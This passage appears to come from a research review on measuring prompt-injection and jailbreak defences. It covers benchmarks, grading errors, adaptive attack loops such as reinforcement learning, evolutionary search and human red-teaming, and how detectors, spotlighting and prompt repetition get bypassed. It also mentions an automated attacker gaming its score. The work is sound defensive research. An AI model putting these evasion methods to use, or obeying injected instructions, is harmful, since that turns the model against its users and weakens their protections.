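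A report of zero successful attacks should also give the sample size. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts on each, when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones that arise in real use, the true share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence (since (1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ is about 0.05). Attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so the rate in real use may be even higher.

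### Repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.5

*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes a chart from Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.5. In the chart, attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues present these figures as results for indirect injection in coding, but Anthropic's system card reports success rates for coding of only 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

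The figures for one, ten and a hundred attempts come from a different test, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The security company Gray Swan built it from attacks that human red-teamers developed in a public arena, choosing those that worked on several models. The 63.0% probably covers direct injections and jailbreaks as well as indirect injections. Anthropic later corrected errors in the grading and reported a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts on the indirect attacks alone.

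If every attempt were independent and had the same 4.7% chance of success, the chance that all *k* attempts fail would be 0.953 multiplied by itself *k* times. The success rates would then be:

- within 10 attempts, 1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%
- within 100 attempts, 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. They probably differ this much because some cases are much easier to break than others. An attacker soon breaks the easy cases, and further successes on them raise the per-attempt rate without adding to the number of broken cases. If case *i* has success probability *p*ᵢ and the average is *p*, the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ can't exceed 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

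A simple mixture of cases comes close to all three figures. If 37% of cases never break and each of the others breaks with probability 7.5% per attempt, the expected rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures would fit too, and three numbers aren't enough to identify the true one. Attempts may also be related, since an attack's failure on a case is evidence about how similar attacks will do on it. Either way, a tester can't calculate the rate at a hundred attempts from the rate at one.

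After a hundred attempts, 37% of cases were still unbroken, so these figures don't support Narisetty and colleagues' claim that the model's failure probability climbs towards certainty with repetition. The unbroken cases aren't necessarily safe, because a new kind of attack might break them. Willison's advice that developers should assume a motivated attacker will succeed holds either way.

Anthropic has since retired ART because its models scored too well on it for the results to distinguish between them. Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Opus 5's attack success rate was 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls that model its most robust yet on this benchmark. Comparisons between companies may not be like for like,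 because Anthropic tested Claude without added safeguards but tested competitors through their public services, which may include some.

### False positives and utility

An attack success rate means little without the false positive rate and the utility, which is how much legitimate work the system still completes. For example, an assistant that refuses to read any email has an attack success rate of zero, but it can't do legitimate work that involves reading email.

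Even a small false positive rate matters because attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile and a detector wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 100 harmless emails for every attack it could catch. A user who keeps losing legitimate messages may turn the detector off.

Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off when it updated its browser safeguards alongside Opus 4.6. The new version produced 15 times fewer false positives in real traffic. In tests on that model, attacks succeeded in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%) with the new safeguards, compared with one (0.26%) with the old ones. The attack success rates alone would suggest that the safeguards had got worse.

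*Gandalf the Red* uses a threat model called D-SEC, which treats attackers and legitimate users as separate groups, allows for interactions of several steps, and expresses the balance between security and utility in a form that developers can optimise. The researchers collected 279,000 attacks from a public game in which people tried to trick AI systems, and added data from benign users. Separating the two groups matters because people playing a hacking game don't write like customers, so their messages can't show how often a defence would block a real customer.

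The study also found that defences built into the model, such as extra wording in the system prompt, can make a system less useful even when they block nothing. For example, an assistant warned about hostile emails might write vaguer summaries. Counting blocked requests would not reveal this, so testers also have to measure the quality of the completed work.

Evaluations should measure utility both with and without an attack. Some detectors block the whole task when they flag a document, so an attacker who can't steal the contract could still prevent the user from getting her summary. If the threat model includes disruption, this counts as a successful attack.

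### What the main benchmarks can show

HarmBench, the test set that Li and colleagues used, lets researchers compare jailbreaks and defences on the same harmful requests. It doesn't test whether an agent obeys instructions in a stranger's email. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so researchers also have to test models on harmless requests.

AgentDojo tests agents in simulated settings such as email and banking. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. A tester can therefore see both whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The standard attacks are fixed, so a good result shows resistance only to those attacks, and an attacker who studies the defence may still succeed.

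OpenPromptInjection uses ordinary language tasks, such as question answering, summarisation and text classification, and inserts a second task into the text the model is given. It is simpler to run than a simulated office and tests whether a model switches to the inserted task. It can't test whether an agent would take a damaging action, because the model has no tools.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform that runs the same defences on several benchmarks to find out whether results on one carry over to another. It also adds its own tests on 13 datasets. In these, an attacker plants a phishing link, an advertisement, a false notice that the user's access has lapsed, or a false report of a system failure, and words it to suit the surrounding document. One version of the attack states this task directly, while in another a program rewrites the attack in response to what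 the defence does.

The table shows some of their results as percentages. The last column is utility without an attack, and the other columns are attack success rates.

| Defence | OpenPromptInjection | AgentDojo | PIArena, direct attack | PIArena, attack that adapts | PIArena utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 42 | 56 | 99 | 74 |
| PISanitizer (removes suspicious text) | 4 | 7 | 11 | 86 | 74 |
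| SecAlign++ (trains the model) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 21 | 58 |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 0 | 32 | 26 | 45 | 55 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 0 | 22 | 30 | 92 | 66 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0 | 15 | 27 | 79 | 72 |
| Attention Tracker (detector) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

All four detectors stopped every attack on OpenPromptInjection, but three of them missed many on AgentDojo and PIArena. Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o for AgentDojo, but they used the same small model, Qwen3-4B, for OpenPromptInjection and their own PIArena datasets, so a change of model doesn't explain the difference between those two. The fourth detector, Attention Tracker, stopped nearly every attack on PIArena but also prevented most of the system's useful work.

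A defence that preserves utility on one benchmark may not preserve it on another. With DataFilter, a defence that tries to remove injected instructions, an agent completed 68% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 52% without it. On WASP, a benchmark of web pages, DataFilter cut utility from 62% to 6%. A vendor could accurately report only the AgentDojo result, and buyers wouldn't know that the product would be nearly useless for browsing.

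PIArena also shows that prompt injection is hard to define. In one test, Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents that a model used to answer questions. The false text needn't contain any instruction, and the model is supposed to rely on the documents. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 81% of the time. Seven of the eight defences left the rate between 44% and 82%, and the eighth, Attention Tracker, had already reduced utility on that dataset to zero. The defences will therefore look much worse to a tester who counts this as prompt injection than to one who counts it as misinformation.

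### Grading the results

Code can grade many injection tests by checking whether the agent sent the file or made the payment the attacker asked for. Anthropic first used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade its browser tests and later switched to checks written in code. Researchers often use a language model to grade jailbreak tests, because code can't easily judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

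Rando and colleagues describe several ways such graders can give wrong results. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the target may also fool the grader, which then records a harmful answer as safe. The grader may also resemble the defence. If a developer filters answers with the same model that grades them, the grader will rate every answer that gets through as safe, and the defence will score perfectly no matter how many harmful answers it misses.

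Testers can reduce these errors by checking a sample by hand. Geng and colleagues inspected 100 of their model's judgments and found 98% of them correct. They also ran the grader with no attack present and got a success rate of about 1%, because some legitimate answers happened to complete the injected task. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests and checked every apparent success by a majority vote of three judge models. Voting removes one judge's isolated mistakes, but not a mistake that all three share. Checking only the apparent successes also can't recover harmful answers the first grader missed.

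For dangerous technical subjects, a grader needs to know how much usable detail an answer contains. A rubric lists the details that matter and gives marks for each, so a vague or wrong answer scores low even if the model agreed to help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a ten-point rubric for laboratory instructions written by AI. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing. AISI tested some of the instructions in a real laboratory to see whether the scores matched the results. It designed the rubric to measure models' abilities, but the same approach suits jailbreak tests, because a model can comply and still give instructions that fail.

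The experts who write a rubric may leave out a detail that matters, and a grading model may give marks to a confidently worded answer that a specialist would recognise as wrong. Rando and colleagues point out that people who aren't experts also struggle to grade such answers, since they can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would produce a working one.

### Hours to a first jailbreak

A success rate is less useful when persistent experts always succeed eventually. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one strategy that works across many forbidden requests, for every system it has tested. It therefore also records how long its experts take to find one. For two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The experts used an already public attack on the older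 system but had to develop their own for the newer one.

The time needed to jailbreak a model varies greatly between subjects and companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. A developer that reports only the longest time may be describing the one subject it has defended well. A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its robustness. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

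Davies calls the time it takes to find a jailbreak a rough metric. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know. His team had been developing its methods for two years, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. But once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next person can copy it in minutes unless the developer has fixed the weakness. Hours of expert work therefore estimate only the effort needed to discover an attack.

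A tester who reports how long it took to find a jailbreak should also report the attackers' experience, access and tools, the subject they attacked, and the standard a jailbreak had to meet. If a team stops after 40 hours without finding one, the result is "more than 40 hours", and counting it as exactly 40 in an average would understate how hard the system was to break.

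## Testing a defence with attackers who adapt to it

An attacker can study a new defence, try an attack, see what happens and try again. A test that doesn't allow for this can make a weak defence look strong. PISanitizer, for example, looked strong on PIArena until the attacks adapted.

A static attack uses text fixed in advance, without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack uses text that the tester designs or optimises against that particular defence.

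### What a fixed set of attacks can show

Suppose a detector blocks all 500 hostile emails in a published test set. This shows that it recognises those emails and probably similar ones. It is weaker evidence about future attacks than the same result would be in most of machine learning, where future cases come from the same source as the test set. An attacker can discard any wording the detector blocks and needs only one that it misses. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for prompt injection, describes a fixed set as measuring robustness to "a frozen distribution".

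Published attacks also become outdated, because newer models often resist them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attack against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and it never succeeded. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have appeared to stop the attack every time. When they searched for new wording, they succeeded in 75% of cases against the same undefended model.

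Static tests are still a good way to find failures. They take little effort to run and are repeatable, and a defence that lets known attacks through has a problem whatever else it can do.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had already learned this from programs that label images. An attacker can make such a program mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The usual attack follows the program's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a wrong label more likely. A defence that makes the gradient useless can therefore look strong, because this attack no longer finds the altered images that still fool the program.

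In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker set in each defence's paper.

One of the seven defences randomly resized and padded each image. The classifier still labelled 32.8% of the images correctly under the strongest attack its developers tried, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random variations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over samples of the variations, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence re-encoded the colours of the pixels. Its developers combined it with training on attack images and reported 80% accuracy. A better attack cut this to 30%, lower than the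 same kind of training had achieved without the new encoding.

Testing then appeared to improve. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences, most of which had passed such tests, and broke all of them with well-known tools. A common fault was that a defence's developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. A buyer told that a vendor used adaptive attacks should therefore ask what the attackers changed to suit the vendor's defence.

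Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed a different one. That conclusion is weaker now that language models can read a description of a defence and write attacks to suit it. But language models are also harder to attack with the older methods, because a program can't change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel. GCG, an optimiser that produces strings of gibberish, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a 20-token suffix.

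### How Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, published their study in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and for each one chose the attack they thought most likely to work. All their attacks repeat the same four steps:

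1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score them by running them against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the candidates, or the method of producing them, and go round again.

A static test stops after the second step. The study used four versions of the loop.

| Version | What proposes the text | What guides the next attempt | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | A program that swaps tokens | The model's gradients | One jailbreak defence |
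| Reinforcement learning | A language model that the researchers train during the attack | The target's replies and a score written for each defence | Five rounds a session, 32 sessions a sample |
| Evolutionary search | A language model that rewrites earlier attempts | The target's replies and another model's marks out of ten | Up to 800 queries a scenario |
| Human red-teaming | Over 500 people in a competition | A live view of the agent's reasoning and tool calls | 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes |

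In the reinforcement learning version, the attacking model submits a text, sees the reply and the score, and revises the text. It does this five times per session, and the best score counts as the session's result. Training then adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well across sessions. The researchers also gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper describing the defence, so it started with the knowledge a determined attacker would have. Against one defence, it failed at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the design.

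The evolutionary search keeps a pool of the best past attempts of several different kinds, so that it doesn't narrow to one idea too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of these attempts with their results and writes new ones. The marks out of ten show progress before any attempt succeeds, whereas with only a yes or no the search would be random until then.

In the competition, participants wrote text to go inside AgentDojo's simulated tool results, and code checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep experimenting after an attack worked.

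The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's own evaluation and so used different benchmarks, models and attacks. A comparison could mislead, as it could in the competition, where a larger share of people's submissions succeeded with one detector switched on than with it off, on five of the six models. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. People of varying skill put varying effort into each challenge, so the share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of the defence.

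The study also left out defences in which an agent sets its plan before reading any outside content, because most of the chosen attacks could not work against them. So the results don't show that every kind of defence fails.

People and the evolutionary search attacked the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. A tester using only the search would have missed about nine breakable scenarios. However, the comparison favours the people, because the search had one run at each scenario while up to several hundred people could try it. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

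### Adapting compared with trying again

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts than a static one, as well as feedback. A high success rate could therefore come from repetition alone, so a tester needs evidence that separates the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, attacked eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 100 test cases in which a tool result contained an instruction to harm the user or steal data. With no defence, the Llama agent obeyed only 9% of these instructions as originally written. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence, on each agent they tested it with.

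For two of the defences, Zhan and colleagues also tested strings they had optimised against the undefended agent. The table compares these with strings optimised against the defence itself. Both kinds were heavily optimised, so most of the difference in their results should come from whether they were optimised against the defence.

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without regard to the defence | Optimised against the defence |
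|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Blocking improbable text | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

These attackers could see the weights of both the agent and the defence, which an outsider attacking a commercial email assistant can't. The models were small even for their time, and Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations of defences. The results show that the weaknesses existed, but not how easily an outsider would have found them.

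In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave the attacker only the defender's replies and the result of each attempt. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios. In one, an assistant must decide whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker controls the author's reply to the reviewers. Across 945 contests of up to 15 rounds, three models each played both attacker and defender. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time, as an email assistant might with each new message.

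The table shows the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

| Defender | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three. The overall rate was still rising at round 15, so it could have been higher with more rounds. The abstract of Jain and colleagues' paper on the ICML site gives slightly higher rates for 15 rounds, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%.

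Jain and colleagues tested whether memory mattered by rerunning three of the scenarios with attackers that had 15 attempts but couldn't see their earlier attempts or the replies. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers that could see the history won 13. The sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be chance, and it shows that attackers succeeded in these scenarios mostly by learning from their earlier attempts.

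They also saved the successful attacks and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on a different model. This drop is close to a direct measure of how much weaker a test becomes when a tester reuses last year's successful attacks as a fixed test set for a new model.

The replay result is also relevant to the most recent evidence that models have become robust. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public arena now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Although people invented those attacks, reusing them on a new model is a static test.

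Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then attacked with teams of language-model agents that search in parallel, share notes and can see the best attempts so far. These teams still reliably made models follow instructions in tool results, including models that had looked robust in the arena. Attacks worked better against every target when the attackers used more capable models. In 2025 people found attacks that the best automated search missed, but by November 2026 automated attackers were finding weaknesses that attacks collected from people no longer exposed.

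Most of the attackers' goals in this study were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a health measurement during a request about tutoring. These goals test whether a model obeys outsiders at all, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that fails might still refuse a more harmful instruction, such as forwarding a contract. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could chain harmless steps into a harmful result. They switched off Gemini's usual protections, so their results apply to the models and not to Google's products.

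The gap between static and adaptive results depends on the attacker as well as the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rate of the strongest attack on each defence, averaged across defences. On one small model, this average rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, and a stronger attacker might have widened them.

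### How adaptive tests go wrong

The most obvious problem is a weak attacker. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examines Sabre, an image defence originally evaluated without an adaptive attack. In that evaluation, a 100-step attack did worse than a single-step one, a warning sign that the longer attack was malfunctioning. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

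Language-model attackers vary widely too. In Jain and colleagues' contests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 14.3% of its attacks on itself, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 2.9% of its attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Some attacking models refuse to write attacks, and a tester may mistake their refusals for a strong defence. Testers also lack an effective standard tool. Kurakin and colleagues found only one reproducible adaptive attacker with public code, and it rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. Most researchers keep their attackers private for fear of misuse.

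An automated attacker can also learn to raise its score without achieving the real goal. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker had to make a model print a word, and it could choose both the word and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The higher score was almost useless for judging the defence, so the researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

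The same thing can happen when code checks the final result. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a code reviewer should reject a vulnerable program, and the check counts any approval as a win for the attacker. Some attackers won by submitting a repaired version, which the reviewer was right to approve. When Jain and colleagues excluded approvals that appeared to involve repairs, the number of successful attacks in the 945 contests fell from 108 to 97. When they instead counted any appearance of a protected string, even inside a refusal, the number rose to 152.

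An attack can also miss a weakness if the score guiding its search is badly chosen. Tramèr and colleagues found that several evaluations had optimised a score that didn't track success, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed. It helps to use one score to guide the search and a stricter check to decide whether the attack succeeded. Kurakin and colleagues give an attack partial credit for making the agent call the right tool, but count it as successful only if the details of the call are also almost exactly right.

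Tests can also stop too soon. In the 500-round campaigns of *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on a model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a 200-round test would have missed the failure.

Many of these errors are more likely when people test their own defence. A successful attack can prevent a publication or a sale, so they have little reason to keep trying after the first few attacks fail. But they also know the design best, so they are well placed to break it, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time trying by hand.

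An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static attack, so a good one should do at least as well. If it does worse, the testers may not have tried hard enough to adapt. When Narisetty and colleagues tested a defence that enforces rules outside the model, the static attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and their adaptive attack 2.6%. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that adapting helped. They acknowledge that they used only one weak model and one family of adaptive attack, and write that their result means only that the defence "held against this test".

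### When a failed attack counts as evidence

An attack can fail because the defence works or because the attack is poor. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check for a poor attack by planting a weakness. The researchers kept most of an image classifier but replaced its last layer with one trained so that a successful attack was certain to exist within the allowed changes. They then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation on the altered classifier. If the attack failed there too, its failure against the real defence was only weak evidence that the defence worked.

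The attacks used to evaluate eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For defences with a detector, they added a second check in which the attacker must trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the first check by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

A tester can adapt this idea, and the older advice on image classifiers, to an email assistant:

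1. Finish the defence, write down the threat model and only then begin the attack. If the developer later changes the defence, attack it again.
2. Put the attacker's request in the user's own turn, with the defence off. If the assistant still doesn't send the contract, the test is faulty, because either the assistant can't do the task or the check doesn't recognise success.
3. Run the attack in an email, still with the defence off. If it fails here, its failure against the defence is no evidence that the defence helped.
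4. Plant a gap. For example, make the filter ignore messages about one project, don't tell the attackers, and see whether they find it.
5. Plot success against the number of attempts. More attempts and more access should never make a competent attacker do worse, and the search should continue well past the point where the curve flattens.
6. Read a sample of the failures. Refusals by the attacking model, crashes and near misses all mean that the attack needs more work.
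7. Bring in people who didn't build the defence, tell them how it works, and use more than one kind of automated attacker.

If the attack passes these checks and still fails, that is evidence that the defence works, but only against attackers like those in the test. The evidence also weakens as attackers improve. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* why passing such checks isn't proof. Researchers had begun to treat five known warning signs of a weak attack as a complete test, but a defence could show none of them and still appear strong because of a broken gradient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), itself a checklist, warns readers not to follow it mindlessly.

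### Whether an unlimited budget is a fair test

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. One objection is that real attackers have limited money and patience, and a service can block people who keep trying. On this view, a defence is adequate if only expensive attacks can break it.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that a good result reflects a strong defence rather than a weak attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the computing power needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if no attacker could obtain that much. An attack that takes a cluster of ordinary graphics processors a day is within an attacker's reach.

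Athalye and colleagues had similarly argued that one defence is no more robust than another if the only difference is that finding an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This is convincing for seconds, but less so for the hours that AISI's experts have needed to find some universal jailbreaks, because a developer monitoring its service may catch an attacker in that time.

An attack with an unlimited budget is the right test of a claim that a defence is secure, because it tests whether the defence can prevent the harm under the stated threat model. A fixed budget is useful for measuring the resources a particular attacker would need, which helps a company decide whether a defence is worth buying and how quickly it must notice an attack.

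The search attacks needed few enough queries to worry a defender under either standard. Across the combinations of model and defence that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, counting only the scenarios where the search succeeded. The search had help that an outsider might lack, such as the detectors' confidence scores.

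A realistic budget also depends on where the attacker can practise. A user trying to jailbreak a company's own service has to make every attempt where the company can see it. A stranger attacking someone by email can practise on their own account and send the victim only the email that worked, so limiting how many emails the victim receives would not limit how many the attacker can try.

If testers report the success rate at every number of attempts, as *AutoPI* does, readers can find the rate for the number of attempts they expect from their own attacker.

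## Prompt wording and injection detectors added around a model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt or software around it. The developer of an email assistant, for example, might reword the prompt to make the model less likely to obey a stranger, or run a second program that checks each email for injected instructions. Nine of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked leave the model itself unchanged.

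They ran seven of the nine on the same AgentDojo scenarios, which makes those results easier to compare. The table gives percentages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the GPT-5 Mini column.

| Defence | What it adds | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Marks that separate trusted from untrusted text | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
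| Prompt repetition | A second copy of the user's request | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | A detector | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | A detector | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | A detector | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| PIGuard | A detector | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The attacks covered at most 80 scenarios, so a gap of a few points may be chance.

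### Marking the text that the model should distrust

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three versions developed at Microsoft:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words.
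- Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as Base64.

In each version, the prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested these defences on 1,000 documents containing variations of one attack, which told the model to forget its task and answer with a single keyword. The attack worked more than half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo when it was summarising documents. A warning in the prompt barely helped, and delimiting cut the attack's success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. Datamarking didn't hurt the model's performance on four language benchmarks, but encoding did, because GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes when decoding the text, though GPT-4 handled encoded text much better.

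An attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole answer. The test therefore provides little evidence about subtler attacks, such as an email that lets the model summarise it as asked but adds one extra task.

Hines and colleagues themselves advised against delimiting, since an attacker who learns the symbols can type them too. They recommended a random marker that changes with every request. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*ᵏ, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30.

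Nasr and colleagues reported that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt repetition. The 1% result was for spotlighting on a model its developers had already trained to resist injections, where the same attack succeeded only 5% of the time without an added defence. The adaptive search succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios against both defences on every model except GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting seemed to help that model, but the researchers expect a larger search to break it too.

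Their description of spotlighting mentions only delimiters, and places them around the trusted text. The results may therefore be weaker evidence about datamarking with random markers, or about encoding. Better markers might not have helped much, though, because many of the successful texts were written to look like a required step in the user's task, not to fake a boundary, and marking does nothing to prevent that.

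It is also not certain why marking works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the hostile text, which made the model less likely to act on it but still able to summarise the email. If so, the markers mainly garble the instruction rather than tell the model where it came from. According to the paper, the method will probably work poorly in some languages.

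### Repeating the request and optimising the wording

Prompt repetition, also called the sandwich defence, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the untrusted text is no longer the last thing the model reads. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on GPT-4o with four fixed attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 16.1% to 9.2%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed rose from 80% to 84%.

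Repeating the user's task helps little if the model treats the attacker's request as part of that task. For example, repeating "summarise my unread messages" doesn't contradict an email in which the attacker claims that a message can't be opened until someone receives a copy of the contract.

A well-written fixed attack can get past both defences. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) used one that moves gradually from the document's subject to the attacker's request. On Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded 80% of the time against repetition and 97% against spotlighting with delimiters.

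Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) defends against jailbreaks by adding a string of tokens to every prompt. A program searches for this string, so the developer doesn't have to write a warning by hand. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) describes a search that alternates between two steps. The program first adds the current string to a harmful request and applies the most damaging jailbreak. It then uses the model's gradients to change the string so that the model refuses again. The aim is to find a string that keeps the model refusing under any jailbreak.

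The search can train the string only against jailbreaks it has or can generate. Nasr and colleagues attacked the finished string on HarmBench and succeeded 98% of the time with reinforcement learning and 96% with a gradient-based search. One successful prompt used an ordinary fictional framing. Across all three prompt-wording defences, they found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and the kinds that worked without it.

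### Why an ordinary request is hard to flag

Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design isn't public. A developer can add any of them without changing the main model.

Adaptive search succeeded in 90 to 94% of scenarios against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the fixed attack, which did not use the detectors' scores, succeeded almost as often against PromptGuard and Model Armor as it did with no defence.

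PIGuard held out best, at 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard on, compared with 74% without it. The drop is surprising because, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), PIGuard's developers had specifically tried to avoid false alarms on harmless text that contains words common in attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the extra resistance would survive retuning the detectors to an acceptable false positive rate.

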